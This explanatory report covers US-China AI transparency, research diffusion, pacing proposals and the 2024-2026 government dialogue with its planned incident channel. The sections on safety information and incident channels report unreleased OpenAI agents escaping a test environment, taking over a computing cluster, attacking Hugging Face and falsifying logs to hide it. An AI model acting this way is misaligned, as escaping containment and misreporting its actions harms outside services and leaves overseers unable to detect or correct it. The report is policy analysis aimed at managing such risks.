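# Transparency between US and Chinese AI programmes: effects on shared research and on the pace of capabilities

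## What rival AI programmes can show each other, and what that changes

Transparency between AI programmes means that competitors let each other see part of what they have, what they are doing or how they do it. The most important competitors are the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an accelerating race between them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Companies do most of this work (such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and Moonshot AI in China), so a national "programme" is largely the sum of what a country's companies do. The programme that is ahead is called the leader and the one behind it the follower.

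Sharing research should speed it up, because researchers who can read each other's results need not repeat each other's experiments. Yet some advocates of openness expect a transparent agreement to slow AI down. Plan A, a treaty proposal of July 2026, would open nearly all frontier research to everyone under its rule of total research transparency, and still predicts slower progress than in a race.

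Distinguishing diffusion from the advance of the frontier resolves the contradiction. Diffusion is the spread of methods from the leading programme to others, whether by publication, copying, hiring or spying. The advance of the frontier is the rate at which the best model anywhere improves. Sharing increases diffusion, but its effect on the frontier depends on the limits that come with it. The parties might set a capability ceiling, an agreed upper limit on how capable new models may be, which they can raise together. Before a developer goes ahead, they might also require a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a given model or training run is acceptably safe.

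Transparency slows capabilities development only indirectly, by making an agreed limit believable. Neither side will hold back for long unless it can verify that the other is keeping the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the difficulty on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

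### Compute, algorithmic progress and model weights

Developers train a model with a program that uses a very large amount of data to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give more capability from the same compute.

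Openness affects these ingredients differently. Seeing a data centre gives a visitor no computing power, but a visitor who understands a new training method can use it at home. The programme that found the method still has it, and nobody can take the knowledge back. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model without knowing how to make the next one. A proposal can therefore share one ingredient while protecting another. Plan A, for instance, opens the research but not the weights. A 2026 policy report from IFP, an American think tank, likewise calls for companies to publish more about the automation of their research and for government-backed security standards against the theft of weights.

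Secrecy at AI laboratories is already only a partial barrier to the spread of capabilities. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, as Moonshot AI did in July 2026 with its "open-weight" model Kimi K3. A developer can also gain some of a stronger model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This requires no access to the stronger model's weights or training method. After Kimi K3's release, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to the Center for American Progress.

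### Status, method and safety information

Status information describes what a programme has and can do, such as its compute, training runs and models' abilities. Suppose one side declares that it has 200,000 advanced chips at a given site, that a training run will occupy half of them until March, and that its best model can find and exploit software flaws without help. The rival could not use this to build a better model, but it could work out how far behind it is and decide whether to hurry. If the two have agreed on a limit, the rival could also check the declaration against other evidence. But it could use the facts to choose a target for sabotage or tighter export controls, so a programme has a reason to keep them secret.

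Outside observation shows only part of what a rival AI programme is doing. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) points out that a data centre training its successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Satellites can find the building, but checking compliance with a limit on what happens inside requires some form of access, or instruments that both sides trust.

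Method information is the code, architectures (model designs), training recipes and experimental findings that a programme uses to get its results. If a recipe reaches the same test score with half the compute, a rival that learns it can train a model as good as before with half the compute, or use all its chips to train a better one. Chinese researchers would have an obvious use for such a recipe. According to Sheehan, US export controls have left them with far less compute, and they have been very inventive with it. Method information is the kind that spreads through diffusion, and the kind a leader has most reason to guard.

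Safety information covers incidents, test methods, risk findings and safeguards. In July 2026, as IFP describes, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials begin their talks with China by giving a technical briefing on this incident and taking questions. A Chinese laboratory that heard such a briefing could look for the same behaviour in its own models and fix weak points in its own test environments. Sheehan's first suggestion is to exchange knowledge of how to test for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or deliberately evading human operators' control.

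These categories overlap. A declaration that a model of a certain size has reached a certain ability is status information, but a rival's researchers also learn from it that the ability is achievable and roughly what resources it takes. Test methods are even harder to classify. Sheehan warns of "a fine line" in some areas between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. His rule of thumb is to favour exchanges that help safety far more than capability. He gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which he would want even an adversary to adopt. He offers no way of measuring either percentage, though, and negotiators would need some such measure to sort techniques this way.

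The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making models pursue what their makers intend) and on control of models. The recommendation does not cover proprietary technology. The Center argues that better techniques in these fields do not give a long-term competitive advantage. It adds that publishing could help even if only the American side does it, because Chinese developers might build the techniques into open-weight models that people everywhere use. The claim about competitive advantage seems too strong, because a model that does what its users intend is also a better product. The case for publishing holds even so, since a laboratory that loses a little commercial ground by sharing a safeguard can still be better off if its rival's models stay under control.

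### When shared research still means slower research

A small calculation shows how much of a limit it takes to outweigh the effect of sharing. All its numbers are invented.

In a simple example, two equally strong programmes each make 10 useful findings a year. They work on similar problems, so 4 of the 10 are the same on both sides and each programme has 6 that the other lacks. Without an agreement, 30% of those 6 still leak to the rival, so each side has its own 10 findings and 1.8 from the other, or 11.8 a year. With full sharing, each has its own 10 and all 6 from the other, or 16. If nothing else changes, openness raises each side's yearly total by about 36%.

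The agreement might also reduce research effort. If findings, including the ones both sides make, fall in proportion to effort, then at 80% of the old effort each side learns 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 findings, still more than the 11.8 it learned before. The two effects cancel out at about 74% of the old effort (11.8 / 16). If the agreement cuts effort by more than about 26%, both programmes learn more slowly than they did as closed rivals, even though each sees everything the other finds.

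The break-even cut depends on the assumptions. If 60% of the rival's unique findings had already leaked before the agreement, sharing would add less and a cut of 15% would be enough. With no leakage, the cut would have to exceed 37.5%. Assuming that findings fall in proportion to effort also makes a slowdown look easier to achieve. Researchers may drop their least promising experiments first, and if findings grew only with the square root of effort, the break-even cut would rise to about 46%. Open programmes could also divide the work between them. If they stopped all duplication and put that effort into new problems, full sharing would yield 20 findings a year instead of 16, and the cut would have to exceed 41% even if findings fell in proportion to effort.

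The difference between diffusion and progress at the frontier is easier to see when the programmes are unequal. In this example, the leader makes 10 findings a year and the follower makes 5, of which 4 duplicate the leader's. Leakage stays at 30%.

| Findings learned per year (invented numbers) | No agreement | Full sharing, same effort | Full sharing, effort cut by 20% | Break-even cut in effort |
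|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal programmes | 11.8 | 16 | 12.8 | 26% |
| Leader | 10.3 | 11 | 8.8 | 6% |
| Follower | 6.8 | 11 | 8.8 | 38% |

With a 20% cut, the leader slows from 10.3 findings to 8.8, while the follower speeds up from 6.8 to 8.8. The same agreement increases diffusion and slows the frontier in the same year. The leader loses its lead in knowledge, but its lead in capability may last longer, because a programme needs compute to turn findings into a model, and an agreement can share findings without equalising the supply of chips.

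Sharing method information raises the reward for cheating on an agreement to slow down. Suppose the two equal programmes agree to cut effort by 30%. If both comply, each learns 11.2 findings a year. If one keeps its full effort and hides the extra 3 findings in a covert project (AI development concealed from the other party in breach of the agreement), it can learn up to 14.2. That is more than the honest side gets and more than the 11.8 the cheater would have learned in an open race. An agreement with more sharing therefore needs better verification and a sufficient response window, the time a country has to act after the other side secretly resumes development.

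### The calls for coordinated pacing in 2026

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in one early count and more than 1,300 later, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The employees wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. OpenAI responded that acceleration may at some point be so high that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", in a post that The Business Times quoted in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. In September Anthropic's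 chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The Center for American Progress also quotes Anthropic's call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as favouring "coordinating to slow down future development as needed".

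By pacing, Amodei means that companies would take the time they need to make models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would not stop. IFP would first identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. Past a set threshold, it would encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research into safety work or applications of existing models. It adds that models might still improve much faster under such a scheme than they do today. "Slowdown" here means slower than the acceleration that IFP fears, not necessarily slower than the present pace.

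Sources disagree on whether that acceleration has begun. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. IFP found that Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP also cites a forecast from the evaluation organisation METR, based on a simple model, that AI systems will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

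Amodei's first step would give outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. They could see a good deal of information about the company's methods but report only whether it keeps its commitments. His third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and there he wants much less information to cross the border. He also backs chip controls, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). He restated the position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In May his company, Anthropic, had argued in *2028*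 (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The columnist in The New Indian Express objects that this asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

The two aims are compatible if a short slowdown is enough. A leader can then use part of its lead for safety work, keeping its methods closed and needing no one's consent. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Replying for the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Both figures are estimates, not measurements. If Lifland is right, the leader cannot gain enough time alone,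 and it has to let the follower see enough of its programme to make a joint limit believable.

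## How much AI research already passes between the United States and China

American and Chinese AI developers already learn a good deal from each other without a transparency agreement. An agreement would add to this exchange, so its effect on diffusion depends on how much information already passes between them. Researchers have measured some channels fairly well, notably joint papers and the abilities of downloadable models, but they know much less about the others.

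### Published papers and co-authors

Anyone who reads a published paper can learn about methods, and sometimes about safety, and this information flows both ways between the United States and China. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a team at Microsoft's laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia, introduced "deep residual nets" in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. Fist (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek had based its core methods directly on breakthroughs by American researchers.

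Bucknall and colleagues report that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more, in absolute numbers, than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

Large countries will have many joint papers even if they have no special tie. In 2021, for example, France shared 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, while the 198 were only 5% of Italy's. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, therefore compared the real numbers with what chance would produce. Using almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, they counted how often each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited each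 other in each year. They then generated random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total number of links and its number of partner countries.

Measured this way, the United States and China have moved apart since 2000. Their joint papers and mutual citations increased, but more slowly than their output would predict, and the shortfall grew. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back, but the method used cannot show why. Government pressure can explain only part of it, since the China Initiative, the US campaign of investigations into Chinese researchers, began in 2018, long after the two countries began to move apart.

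Methods can also pass through third countries. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have all drawn closer to both the United States and China in AI research. But the study covers AI papers only up to 2021, before the US chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT. A count of papers also leaves out work that companies do not publish.

### Researchers who change country

Researchers who move between the two countries carry knowledge that seldom reaches a paper, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run stable. They move mainly to the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

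China learns about methods through this channel when researchers return or talk to former colleagues. It also recruits foreign scientists directly through programmes such as Qiming, as Fist told the committee. This evidence consists of general observations and salary comparisons, so it shows the direction of the flow better than its size.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models flow mainly from China to the rest of the world. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese laboratories began to develop and release these models after two shocks in late 2022, the American chip controls and ChatGPT. American companies that download a model do not get the data and experiments behind it, but they can test it and so gain status information about what a Chinese competitor can do.

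The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough measure of the lag between the countries. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind on average, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it compared the best open model with earlier leaders to find the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favours open models, and requiring a higher score outright lengthens the lag to six months.

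*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covers only cyber abilities. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has few tests of that type. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

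These lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability it saw in two American models in April 2026.

The estimated gap between US and Chinese models can depend more on the choice of tests than on the choice of models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind, but CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44% and 78%.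 Developers can tune a model to tests they know, so public scores tend to make the trailing model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between the two countries since 2023 when comparing them directly. Its *Open-weight models* page also gives a cyber estimate from October 2026. The figures below measure different things.

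| Estimate | Comparison | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | General | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | General | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
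| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

### Distillation

Distillation transfers a model's abilities, but not its weights or the method used to train it. The current dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models, though American developers can also distil open Chinese ones.

Distilling a model need not take much text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's model Claude.

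Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When developers distilled R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion weights, that model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on a test of advanced science questions, against 71.5%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence of this kind that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective, but not ten times.

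A developer can limit distillation by not selling its best model. Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the April jumps. Distillation also does not replace the long trial-and-error training through which models learn to reason in many settings, so the follower still has to do that training itself.

### Theft

Weights and code could pass from American companies to Chinese ones through theft. How much is stolen is very hard to estimate, because thieves hide what they do and victims may not notice a theft or may prefer not to report it.

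Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that stolen weights do not explain why Chinese models are close to American ones. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, attributes the closeness instead to evasion of the existing controls and illicit use of American models. Chinese models have also lagged by a steady amount, so a Chinese company probably has not stolen and released a leading model, which would have almost closed the gap. This evidence does not rule out stolen code, or a stolen model in secret use.

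Chip smuggling is better documented. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Smuggling moves compute across the border rather than research, but it can also shorten the lag.

### Why a lag in months does not measure diffusion

A lag of seven months reflects how long American methods take to reach China, how much compute Chinese developers have, and what they discover for themselves.

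In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. A rough calculation suggests that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lag by a year or more even if it learned each new method at the same time as the leader. Fist estimates that the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. If better methods account for all of this fall and the follower's compute stays the same, it needs about 20 months to match the leader's current model, because 4 to the power 20/12 is about 10. If its compute doubles every year, it needs about 13 months.

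The measured lags are shorter than that, so Chinese companies must be making up for some of the missing compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. At Fist's rate, better methods across the industry would account for a factor of about two over those months, leaving a factor of about six to explain. Moonshot's own research, copied methods, distillation and tuning to the benchmarks could all have contributed, but we can't tell from the lag how much each did.

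Chinese companies also do their own research. DeepSeek developed more efficient methods for handling long texts and for training models to reason, and Epoch AI cites both as signs of excellent research judgement. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy finished training recipes.

Copying takes time as well. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. An academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

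### The dispute over distillation and chips

In a paper of May 2026, Anthropic argues for making the lag longer. It says that compute is the main constraint on Chinese developers, and that more compute also leads to better methods because a company with more chips can run more experiments. It therefore recommends that the United States stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and act against distillation. If the United States does this, Anthropic believes it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A lead of that length is at least plausible, since the calculation above gave 13 to 20 months for a follower with no help from distillation.

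Anthropic argues that a long US lead over China would have safety benefits. When competitors are level, it says, companies feel pressure to release models without proper tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go better when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its proposals would hold back companies that compete with it.

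The White House science office made a similar accusation in a memorandum issued before the May summit in Beijing. It alleged that actors based mainly in China were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts and calls the practice industrial espionage. But it also asks Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal, so the law is evidently less settled than that term implies.

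Some Chinese commentary supports the factual part of the charge. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports the memorandum as an allegation and concentrates on the chip controls. It argues that Washington wants to keep its dominance and stop China from catching up without losing the Chinese market.

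The US government had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but by late May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none. President Trump blamed China's wish to develop its own chips. Fudan University replied that American conditions were a cause of the delay. The US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access.

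The two sides also describe China's chip industry very differently. According to Fudan University, Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in their home market in 2025. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Both can be true, because Chinese companies can supply much of their home market while it remains short of chips.

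In May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly any lead can shrink. But on cyber tasks, the British and American testing bodies' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest leading models. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months is at the low end of Amodei's range.

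### What an agreement would add to the flow

An agreement adds less if much of the research already leaks between the two countries. In the earlier invented example of two equal programmes, the gain from full sharing falls from 36% to 18% if leakage rises from 30% to 60%. None of the measurements above gives the real percentage of leakage.

An agreement to share methods would also benefit the two sides unevenly. American companies would learn relatively little that is new, because they can already download Chinese models and study the methods that Chinese developers publish. Chinese companies would gain much more, because they can get answers from American models but not the methods used to build them. Both sides have a similar gap in status information, because outsiders can test a released model but cannot see an unreleased one or a training run in progress.

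This baseline is changing. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models closed, and the US government is trying to stop distillation. If both trends continue, less will pass between the two countries without an agreement, so an agreement to open research would add more than it would today.

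## The official dialogue from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. They plan to exchange safety information, but have not agreed to open their research to each other or to limit how fast their companies improve models. The dialogue therefore has little effect on how methods spread through papers, open models and distillation.

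### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The Geneva talks took place in May 2024. According to Chinese state radio, quoted in 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, the delegations discussed technological risks, global governance and ways to support AI development. The Chinese side also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House said that American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced a commitment.

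In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement restricts one use of AI but doesn't limit how capable models may become, and it included no inspections or other verification. Either government could therefore keep it without disclosing anything to the other or slowing its development of better models.

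President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a more regular arrangement. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In remarks carried by Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*, he said the two countries should promote "the development and governance of AI" together. At the White House in September, Xi likewise said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and manage it well.

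### The September agreement

The dialogue took shape in trade negotiations. American and Chinese economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, just before Xi's talks with Trump, and China's commerce ministry listed the understanding on AI among the results of the teams' meetings. According to the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue. They held its first session during the same round of trade talks and exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue has two senior leaders who already meet often, but the arrangement also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs and exports, which could delay the dialogue.

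Both governments published the results of the summit as Xi's visit ended. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry included AI in an eight-point consensus. The two texts agree in substance on a dialogue about risks and benefits, another round by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also decided to speed up work on military crisis communications.

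The two accounts differ on the new forum's name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept the usual term and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. The difference is probably only in wording, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

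A more important disagreement is over the role of other countries. Three days after Xi's visit, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November. The two governments can warn each other of accidents without settling this disagreement, but they would find it harder to set a capability ceiling, because developers in other countries would eventually have to respect it too.

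### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. The plan to exchange testing practices was more concrete than September's general exchange of views. Bessent added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

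Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that under their agreement a person should always take part when armed forces use AI to reach a decision, and that commanders should not leave major operations to AI alone. This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to military operations in general.

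The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems in its report of the meeting, and VOA notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

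The wording Bessent gave also leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. On the looser reading, an army could let AI choose hundreds of targets after one approval.

Trump described the outcome more broadly. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as announcing "joint guardrails" and saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump named no specific rule in those remarks.

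### The missing report of the November round

It is unclear whether the next session of the dialogue took place. The only report that gives a date, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN, put it on 27 November and described preparations in person and online. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. News searches found no report that the session took place.

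The silence about the AI session is a little surprising. American and Chinese officials held farm talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described them publicly the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. The AI session may have been postponed, or the governments may have met without publicity.

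American officials may also have regarded the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times interpreted the White House's fact sheet that way in September, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but the known result is the military understanding, which does not cover how they would report incidents or test models.

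Expectations for November had differed. American analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, would have counted a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices as a success. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of Chinese state television, set out a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to define and grade AI risks, and to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

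### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn the other that an AI system has done something dangerous or is out of control. The government that is warned can then protect its networks and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Neither government has published a design for such a channel, but the analysts who spoke to VOA described most of the parts it would need.

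A government can share only the incidents it knows about, and private companies run most of the models. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California already has such a rule in SB 53, a law passed in 2025 that gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day deadline allows time for an investigation but is far too long for an urgent warning. The report also goes to a state office, which would have to pass it to whoever ran the channel in Washington. Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China first, because the federal government might move more slowly.

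Even a short deadline starts only when a company notices the problem, so a channel depends on how well companies monitor their own models. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing would not have heard until a week after the attack, even if OpenAI had reported it within an hour of finding out.

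Once a government has a report, it must decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other side about. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly meets Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

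A low reporting threshold gives earlier warnings and more cases to learn from. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without a record of cases, neither government can learn how the risks develop. But frequent reports also reveal more to the rival about what a country's unreleased models can do, and they may make urgent warnings harder to notice among minor ones. The governments could use two levels, with immediate alerts for incidents that threaten the other country and a periodic summary of the rest.

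Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel suits accidents best, since the country responsible usually wants its rival to know that it meant no harm. No government will announce its own attack, but it might use the channel to warn of an attack by criminals or to deny that it was behind one. The other side would have little reason to believe a denial without evidence. Sisson adds that if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should be told quickly.

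Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They might have only hours to judge, from incomplete logs, whether a model had acted by itself or a human hacker had directed it. The trade officials who lead the dialogue could negotiate the rules, but they could not do this technical work. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests Chinese models.

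The last part is the protection of sensitive details. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on protecting these details. A useful alert includes what happened and when, which systems are at risk, what signs of intrusion to look for and whether the model is still active. It does not need to include the model's weights or how the developer trained it. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, also considers it unnecessary to share model parameters (the weights).

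An alert can still harm the sender even if it leaves out the weights. Suppose a government reports that an unreleased model found an unknown flaw in widely used software and broke into a bank through it. The rival learns that such a model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. If the alert describes the flaw, the rival could also exploit it before others have repaired it. The sender could reduce this risk by first giving only the steps needed for protection, then sending a technical account once the flaw is repaired.

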